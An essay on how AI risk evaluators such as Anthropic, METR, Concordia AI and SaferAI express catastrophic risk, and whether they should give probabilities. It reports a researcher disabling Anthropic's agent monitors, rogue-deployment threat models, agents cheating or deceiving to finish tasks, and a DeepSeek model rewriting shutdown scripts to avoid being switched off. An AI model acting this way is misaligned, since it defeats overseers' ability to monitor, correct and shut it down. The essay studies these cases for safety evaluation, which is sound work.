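Anthropic also changed a rating after the event. It uses automatic filters, called classifiers, meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the record-keeping. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms had no screening that could have kept out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

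After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger.

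Even so, the company raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The original rating was valid only if the filters covered all the relevant traffic. The report did not state this condition, and its authors seem not to have known they were relying on it.

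Rougier and Crucifix criticise a similar condition in climate science, "assuming that the simulator is correct". A scientist who adds those words at least warns the listener. Anthropic gave no warning because it believed its filters were working. That mistake is easier to forgive, but it had the same effect on readers. They wanted to know the risk from Anthropic's models as the company was running them, and were given the risk from models with filters that worked everywhere.

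An evaluator can't list a gap she doesn't know about, but she can allow for one, because protections in large software systems sometimes fail to cover everything. In February she might have asked how likely it was that some of the company's traffic had no filter, and how much that would raise the risk. Anthropic now does something like this in words, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it did not know about. That admission belongs in the rating, because a decision-maker who reads it separately won't know how much risk to add.

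The risk could have been higher than Anthropic had thought even though the gap very probably did no harm. A household that discovers its front door was unlocked for a year, with nothing missing, learns that a burglary was more likely than it had supposed. On the personal view of probability, Anthropic's authors may have fairly stated what they believed in February, but they would have given a higher rating had they known about the gap. "The risk in February was low" leaves out what knowledge the rating was based on, and is an example of the mind projection fallacy.

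### The case for words

Anthropic has reasons to prefer words to numbers. A figure such as 0.03% would make the risk look measured, when it would come from a chain of judgements that might each be wrong by a large factor. Katzav and colleagues made the same complaint about climate scientists who give numbers more definite than their opinions. Anthropic's staff may also not agree on a number. The company wrote in August that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of severe harm once AI can automate nearly all research.

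Putting a risk judgment in words also leaves room for reasons. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They called these points reassuring but not sufficient by themselves, and then examined the main routes to sabotage one by one, so a reader who disagrees can find the weak step. A bare probability would have been much less useful to the outside reviewers, who endorsed the overall assessment but questioned some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

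But an evaluator can keep every page of reasoning and add a probability at the end. A wide range avoids false precision, and Anthropic already gives very wide ranges on other subjects. In the August report, it estimates that AI which automates AI research could produce a 10³ to 10¹⁰-fold effective increase in scale within a year. The upper figure is ten million times the lower one, so no reader would mistake the range for a precise measurement. A risk "between one in a million and one in a thousand" would be just as frank about the uncertainty, and would be enough for decision-makers whose break-even point is one in a hundred.

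Staff who disagree can each give a figure, and the spread between them would be useful to know, so lack of consensus is not a good reason for leaving numbers out either. The stronger objection, as with the 2025 releases, is that a company that expects bad headlines from publishing numbers may publish nothing, or press its evaluators towards a comfortable answer. Using words instead of numbers protects evaluators from some of that pressure, but it also makes it easier for a company to avoid saying anything that a critic could later hold against it.

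People at Anthropic sometimes give numbers for harder questions. One of its researchers has publicly put the probability of human extinction above 10%. This doesn't contradict a rating of "low", because the reports cover only the danger from Anthropic's existing models, and extinction could also come from later models or other companies' models. A reader who confuses the two questions might accuse Anthropic of hiding its real opinion. Giving a number for the narrower question, and stating clearly which event and period it covers, would make that confusion less likely.

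The reports therefore give mixed support to the second premise, that only a personal probability can express total uncertainty. Anthropic's verbal ratings express some of it. Readers could see that the company had raised its rating to "low" because of doubts that no test had measured, but they could not tell whether the new level was above the point at which they would want Anthropic to stop.

### Risk reports, safety cases and who answers for them

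Anthropic's policy at the time of the pilot called for an "affirmative case" once models became capable enough. An affirmative case is a version of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that Anthropic had achieved a level fixed in advance.

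Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has also argued for risk reports over safety cases. A safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough. If a company will proceed even if it can't honestly reach that conclusion, perhaps because its competitors won't wait, requiring a safety case gives it a reason to overstate how safe the system is. A risk report lets the company admit that the danger is greater than it would like.

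This is a good argument for asking how large the risk is before asking whether it is acceptable. It also makes a vague answer harder to excuse. Unlike a safety case, which can fail to meet a set threshold, a risk report has no threshold to meet, so its value depends on how clearly it states the level of risk. A company could move from "very low" to "low" to "medium" over several years without ever having to stop.

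Thresholds can also change. Anthropic used to set its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons at models that could "significantly help" an attacker. In August it changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company says its models may already give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Redefining a threshold can change whether a model counts as crossing it, but should not change an estimate of the probability of harm.

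The third premise is that the decision-maker needs a judgement that someone takes responsibility for. The pilot did this well by naming its four main authors and two internal reviewers. Bowman and colleagues also explained that they did not endorse every concern the reviewers raised. The February and August 2026 reports present the views of Anthropic as a whole. The company has taken responsibility for them in one important way, by publicly correcting a rating that it could have left alone.

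It is less clear whose judgement the August rating was. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages, asked it to review the section on misalignment, and published its review. Claude wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about the models' behaviour from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the reports, had not asked for one.

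A company can answer for a rating by correcting it and accepting blame, but a decision-maker may also want to ask the person who made the judgement what would change it. If the rating was a compromise, perhaps nobody at Anthropic held exactly the published view. If the senior people on each side had written down a probability, they would have known whether they disagreed about the risk by a factor of a hundred or only about which word to use for it.

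## What outside evaluators publish: evidence, verdicts or probabilities

People outside Anthropic can't ask those who argued over "low" and "very low" what they meant, but they can read the company's reports or turn to an evaluator that has seen more than the public has. One such evaluator, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's reports repeatedly since 2025 and has also studied four companies together. It publishes evidence where the companies let it and adds its own verdict. Its headline verdicts on Anthropic use the same words for catastrophic risk that Anthropic uses.

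### Four reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's verdicts hardly varied from one review to the next, although its access and its opinion of Anthropic's reasoning varied a great deal.

| Review | What METR saw | Its view of Anthropic's case | Its verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, interviews | Strong enough to support the conclusion | "Low" in one place, "very low" in another |
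| May 2026 | Report and some non-public material | Inadequate | "Very low" |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Questionable method | Low |
| November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Right about the risk, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed | "Low" |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded each main claim separately for its evidence, its reasoning and whether METR agreed with it. This let METR accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. METR also checked what Anthropic had cut from the public version and found the cuts reasonable. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might act on bad tendencies without spelling out its reasoning, and Anthropic's tests could then miss them. METR wrote that this "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion, but didn't say how confident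 it had been before. The review also calls the same risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later on. Senior people at Anthropic argued over the same two ratings in August 2026.

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

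METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. METR used everything it knew to judge the real risk, instead of only assessing Anthropic's argument, which is close to what Rougier and Crucifix ask of an expert. But some of its evidence existed only because people had already been using the model for months, so the leaders who decided on the release could not have had it. Readers also can't tell how much the new evidence changed METR's view, which METR could have shown by giving one probability based on the report alone and another based on all its evidence.

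Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the result by saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. That verdict is hard to interpret because Anthropic had built its own rating from phrases such as "somewhat likely", which METR may have read differently.

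METR had much better access for its November review. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

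These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But "plausible" could mean 10% or 60%. Either would have been enough to act on under the "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, though someone deciding whether to go beyond the planned precautions would want to know which it was. That person would also have wanted to know in July, nearly four months before the review came out.

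### Numbers for speed

METR is willing to quantify some of its judgements. The November review accompanied a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

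Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's main statistical analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allowed for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of which models to include. Changing an assumption about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The team weighed this against other evidence and said neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it.

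Rougier and Crucifix recommend almost exactly this procedure. The team took account of what its calculation left out, ended up with a somewhat wider range and acknowledged that its members disagreed, rather than presenting the output of one calculation as its opinion. It also estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase, a figure it described as subjective.

Careful wording can also hide information that a number would give. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That limit would fit a factor of 1.1, but in the private report the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

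METR has good reason to be more reluctant to estimate the risk of catastrophe. It had data on the speed of progress and can soon check that estimate against new models, but it has neither advantage with a disaster that has never happened. Readers may also treat a number as firmer than it was meant to be. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, which makes it sound more like the result of a calculation than Brinsa's account does. These are reasons to give a very wide range for catastrophic risk and to explain where it comes from.

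### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's broadest assessment so far is its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the main concern was a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

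METR tested the agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies how they used agents in their daily work. The agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

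METR relied on real incidents to judge whether agents would do something harmful, and gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendencies and staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It collected the incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and rated each on how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had tried to hide. Agents routinely cheated or deceived people to finish hard tasks or seem to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

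The third part of the study dealt with safeguards. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas the software can read much of an agent's reasoning. If it had also been reading the researcher's notes, it would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

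METR concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible" within months.

This conclusion is useful even without a number, because it tells a company's leaders what would protect them. They need to investigate actively and be ready to shut agents down. It gives them much less help in deciding how worried to be, because the wording fits both a 0.01% and a 1% chance of disaster. Suppose, to invent some figures, that there is a 20% chance of a rogue deployment in the coming year, a 5% chance that nobody looks for it in time, and a 1% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. The overall probability is

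20% × 5% × 1% = 0.01%.

Someone more pessimistic might put the three steps at 50%, 20% and 10%, for a combined probability of 1%. Both people could fully agree with METR's conclusion.

METR's forecast has a similar problem. If rogue deployments turn out to be only slightly more robust a few months later, nobody can say whether METR was wrong, because "substantially more plausible" has no agreed meaning. Rougier and Crucifix's scheme requires rewarding experts who turn out to be right, and forecasts like this one provide no basis for doing so, even though the field changes fast enough for METR to check its forecasts several times a year.

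### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, starts *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) from how little anyone knows about the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to undermine its developers. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

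Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to ask outsiders to verify companies' safety claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. In this view, evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. They should then publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

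Cotra expects competing companies to benefit from detailed published evaluations, since they find it legally and socially difficult to share such information in private. If an evaluator publishes enough detail about one company's safeguards, another company can try them. Outside scientists could also contribute. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain less from moving fast than the companies' staff, so they might strike a different balance between speed and safety. Published evidence would also expose weak evaluators. If evaluators report only a general judgement of the risk, a company can hire a friendly one without anyone being able to tell.

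That last point addresses a weakness in Rougier and Crucifix's argument. They worried that a risk manager might prefer an overconfident expert to an honest one, and the auditor in their argument could check only how the manager had chosen the expert. A rival specialist who had the evidence could challenge the expert's conclusion without waiting to see whether the disaster happened.

Cotra's argument rules out a probability given without explanation, but not one published with the evidence and reasoning behind it. An evaluator that publishes both exposes itself to more criticism, because a reader who studies the same evidence can see exactly where they disagree. If the evaluator writes "low" instead of a number, the reader may not notice the disagreement.

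The two sides differ over whether readers should rely on their own interpretation of the evidence. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's site. Cotra says that for anyone who reads the investigation carefully, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Rougier and Crucifix's risk manager, by contrast, consults an expert because the expert's interpretation is better than her own.

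Cotra is right about researchers at other AI companies, who can assess the evidence themselves and could do little with a bare number. But ministers and company board members need a conclusion they can use and the name of someone who will defend it. The Frontier Risk Report is more than 40 pages long, and it takes technical knowledge to see why an agent's behaviour on six benchmarks should make anyone more or less worried. If the evaluator gives only the evidence, someone who knows less about it will have to estimate the danger, perhaps after reading only the summary.

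### When nobody else can see the evidence

Cotra accepts that evaluators won't be able to publish everything. METR left its prompts and computer code out of its Hugging Face investigation, and companies will always want to keep some information from competitors. The omissions were larger in METR's November study of Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

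A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic to explain the missing information. White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic would not give it to the committee either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

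The worry about helping competitors can be a legitimate reason to redact, since anyone who thinks AI research is accelerating dangerously has a reason not to publish instructions for accelerating it. But a company can use the same argument to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers who see only the redacted version can't tell whether it has done so. METR's right to say where a redaction mattered helps them judge, but they still can't see the redacted evidence.

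When the evidence is secret, an evaluator can't publish it in place of a judgement. Brinsa reports that METR admitted readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers also need that judgement to be as clear as possible, because they can't use the evidence to work out what "low" meant. A probability based on secret evidence deserves less trust than one that anybody could check, but the same is true of a verdict in words, which is also harder to use.

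METR could make its secret judgements easier to trust by giving probabilities for things that will become public fairly soon, such as whether a company's next model will pass a particular test. If these forecasts proved accurate, readers would have some reason to believe METR on questions they couldn't check. Accuracy on these forecasts would still be weak evidence about its judgement of catastrophes, which are much rarer and have different causes.

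### Concordia's tests of a DeepSeek model

Concordia AI had the opposite arrangement with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), five named authors tested one of DeepSeek's models for dangerous abilities in five areas, including cyberattacks and biology. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and it had no right to review, change or veto them. Concordia could only send the model requests and read its answers. It had nothing like METR's view of Anthropic's internal data.

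Concordia stated its main conclusion as a comparison. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It also beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests, and might make certain laboratory problems easier to solve.

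A comparison helps someone who wants to know what this model adds when stronger ones already exist, but it doesn't show how dangerous those stronger models are. Concordia stresses that a less capable model may not be safer to deploy, because safeguards matter too. When Concordia's testers kept adapting their attempts to get round the model's defences, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points.

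Concordia measured how the model behaved in tests. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. The higher figure matters more for people who download the model, since they can run it without guardrails. But Concordia often found signs that the model recognised this type of test, so even 40% may be a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use. An evaluator who had watched those tests could estimate how far off the figure was better than most readers could, but Concordia's summary advised caution and left the estimate to the reader.

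The evaluators are clearly responsible for what they published, since DeepSeek could not change any of it. But they take responsibility for much less than Rougier and Crucifix would want, because the summary contains no estimate of how likely anyone is to be harmed. A company deciding whether to build a product on the model would learn a good deal about its weaknesses but would have to judge the danger itself.

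### Who chooses the evaluator, and what its sources can say

Rougier and Crucifix's auditor works for the people who bear the risk. METR does some of an auditor's work for the public, but the public didn't appoint it, and it depends on the companies for access. That access has become much better. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's researchers the same access to its systems as employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The company can still influence what the public learns. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted a summary, let Anthropic edit it, and then signed off on the final version. METR takes responsibility for that version, but a reader can't tell which sentences differ from the draft.

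This arrangement hasn't made METR timid. The May 2026 review was blunt, and METR told the public about redactions that Anthropic might have preferred to leave unexplained. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful with its verdict, and "low" is an easy verdict to agree on. METR may have agreed with Anthropic four times because Anthropic was right each time, or because METR gave it the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can't tell which, and unless somebody can, decision-makers can't reward accuracy when they choose an expert.

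An outside evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. In its first review of Anthropic, METR asked whether any staff had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR's November study drew on interviews with researchers, and the Frontier Risk Report included incidents that companies had disclosed privately.

Such openness could get an employee fired. Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher for mishandling sensitive information, and the researcher replies that the real reason was speaking frankly to an outside evaluator.

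Outsiders would probably lack the information to decide who was right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to inform an outside evaluator may well break a confidentiality rule in doing that job, and a company may enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens everyone else. Even without knowing whose account is correct, an employee who is wondering whether to mention something awkward to the evaluator can be deterred just by hearing that a colleague lost a job and blames it on talking to the evaluator.

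If an employee keeps quiet about a problem, the evaluator will view the company a little too favourably, even though nobody has lied to it or redacted anything. An evaluator who suspects this should raise its risk estimate to allow for problems it hasn't heard about. Readers can't tell from a published verdict of "low" whether the evaluator made this adjustment.

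## Turning benchmark scores into probabilities by asking experts

METR wrote "plausibly" without saying how large a danger it meant. Other researchers have tried to supply a number by breaking a harm into steps, asking experts how much AI would change each step, and combining the answers. Rougier and Crucifix recommended expert elicitation for much the same purpose. The fourth premise of their argument is that elicitation gives a decision-maker something better than her own guess.

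### A chain from attackers to damage

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has applied this approach to cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the chain. The expected damage in a year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Experts estimate each quantity for attackers who get no useful help from AI, and again for attackers using a model with a given benchmark score. The difference is the risk that AI adds. A regulator could compare this added risk with a fixed limit. American aviation authorities, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

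Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 10 times a year and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.3%, the expected number becomes 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years. If each success causes $1 billion in damage, AI adds $20 million a year to the expected damage.

A second expert agrees with all of this except the number of attempts, which she puts at 100.

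| | 10 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without AI | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Damage added by AI | $20 million a year | $200 million a year |

Both experts think AI triples the risk, because they disagree only about a link that AI leaves unchanged. But if the model is worth $100 million a year, releasing it is worthwhile on the first expert's figures and not on the second's. A tenfold disagreement about any one link changes the total tenfold. Disagreements about several links multiply if the same expert is always higher, but partly cancel out if each expert is higher on some links.

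Multiplying the links is also risky because they can affect one another. If an attack becomes more profitable, more criminals will try it, and companies that keep losing money to it will spend more on defence. An expert who answers one narrow question at a time may overlook both reactions.

### One link, two groups, two answers

SaferAI started with a single step in a cyberattack. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large American company's systems, and asked how likely the group was to develop and deploy working malware there. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI.

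The experts estimated how that figure would change if the group had an AI model. To show how capable the model was, the researchers named the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For the five puzzles in the study, those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

For each puzzle, the experts first wrote their own estimate. They then looked at one another's answers, discussed them and gave a final estimate. They did not have to agree, because the researchers would combine the answers mathematically. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), took 15 minutes per puzzle. SaferAI had invited 20 people, and seven stayed to the end. It later excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

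The experts worked in two separate groups. For the hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both gave 38%. The average of the five is 58%, which is far from any expert's own estimate.

The higher group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve these hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The lower group replied, in effect, that real malware involves many connected problems, unlike an isolated puzzle. More exact Cybench scores would not have settled this, because the groups disagreed about what the scores meant. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials, rather than more puzzles of the same kind.

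Discussion influenced the answers. On the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after seeing that the others in the group were close to 25%. Another wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard a puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. That may have been a good reason to change an estimate. But the same expert might have given a much higher estimate in the other group, so agreement within a group is weak evidence that its members are right.

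### Nine models of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then built complete chains of steps for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The steps include getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one has worked. These chances are multiplied together, so small improvements at each step can greatly increase the overall chance of success. For example, raising the chance of each of three steps from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance from 12.5% to 21.6%.

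Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small business. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists SaferAI approached took part. For each link and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten links and five levels, each expert gave up to 50 sets of answers in each of two rounds. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, led a discussion between the rounds.

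To combine the answers, a computer program picks one of the nine experts at random, each with an equal chance. It then draws a value for every link from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible yearly damage. Each round uses only one expert's answers because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts would hide that pattern.

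The experts differed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, and the gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. The average of the combined results was higher than three-quarters of them, which means that a small share of very high estimates had a large effect on the expected damage. A decision-maker would compare that figure with the benefits of release. Some answers also suggested that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

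For the other eight attacks, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware case, which human experts also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower, and the human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's estimate.

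In two of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 seemed to make the world safer, partly because Claude expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the effect came from a statistical problem. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million, but one in a hundred costs $100 million, so the average is about $2 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million leaves out the rare case and halves the expected damage, without any reason to think attacks have become milder.

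AI forecasters have improved since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. A year earlier, the professionals had won easily. But forecasters in those contests predict whether something will happen. SaferAI asks for conditional forecasts of how one thing would change if another were true, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists among the remaining challenges.

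Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders do not improve, and their nine narrow scenarios do not cover all cyberattacks. Rougier and Crucifix would object that the figures do not reflect total uncertainty, but Murray and colleagues at least state their conditions. An evaluator could add the missing steps, starting with the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

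### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, mostly asked for the final probability directly. For its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under different assumptions about AI.

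The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or one such epidemic every 333 years on average. That estimate rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years, if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also used to test Claude Opus 4. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

Experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This comparison is useful even to someone who distrusts the exact probabilities, because many of the experts' doubts could apply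 to both situations. But an AI company can't pass a screening law, and the estimate doesn't show how much its own safeguards would achieve without one.

The forecasters did much worse on timing. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025.

The median expert could now reasonably put the risk below 1.5%. Someone who expects AI to reach a threshold in the 2030s probably imagines a system that is also far better at everything else. If a much less impressive system gets there first, a reasonable expert may conclude that the test was easier than it looked. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not simply switch to 1.5%. AI had passed the threshold by then, yet the median forecaster again put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks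 that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to take the probability for a new benchmark score from an old table of conditional forecasts.

Researchers can also combine surveys with other kinds of evidence, which are less likely to be wrong in the same way. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses forecasts, case studies of past attacks, expert interviews and comparable events in other fields as inputs to a six-parameter model.

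### Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

That later survey is especially useful because some of its predictions could be checked. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a biology laboratory.

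| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came in between. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

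Forecasters as a group clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but they were less clearly wrong about how much AI helps. Their median predictions were a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without, which implies that AI multiplies the success rate by about 2.25. Hong and colleagues could not rule that out, because their confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of an outbreak. A quarter of the forecasters put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Someone can evidently predict how novices will do in a laboratory without knowing how many people would use such skills to cause an epidemic,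 or how well they would do.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small drop is sensible because the trial tested only one step on the way to an epidemic. The answers also moved closer together, but some forecasters may have been following the group, since they had seen one another's predictions as well as the results.

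### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities have a longer record, and most have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

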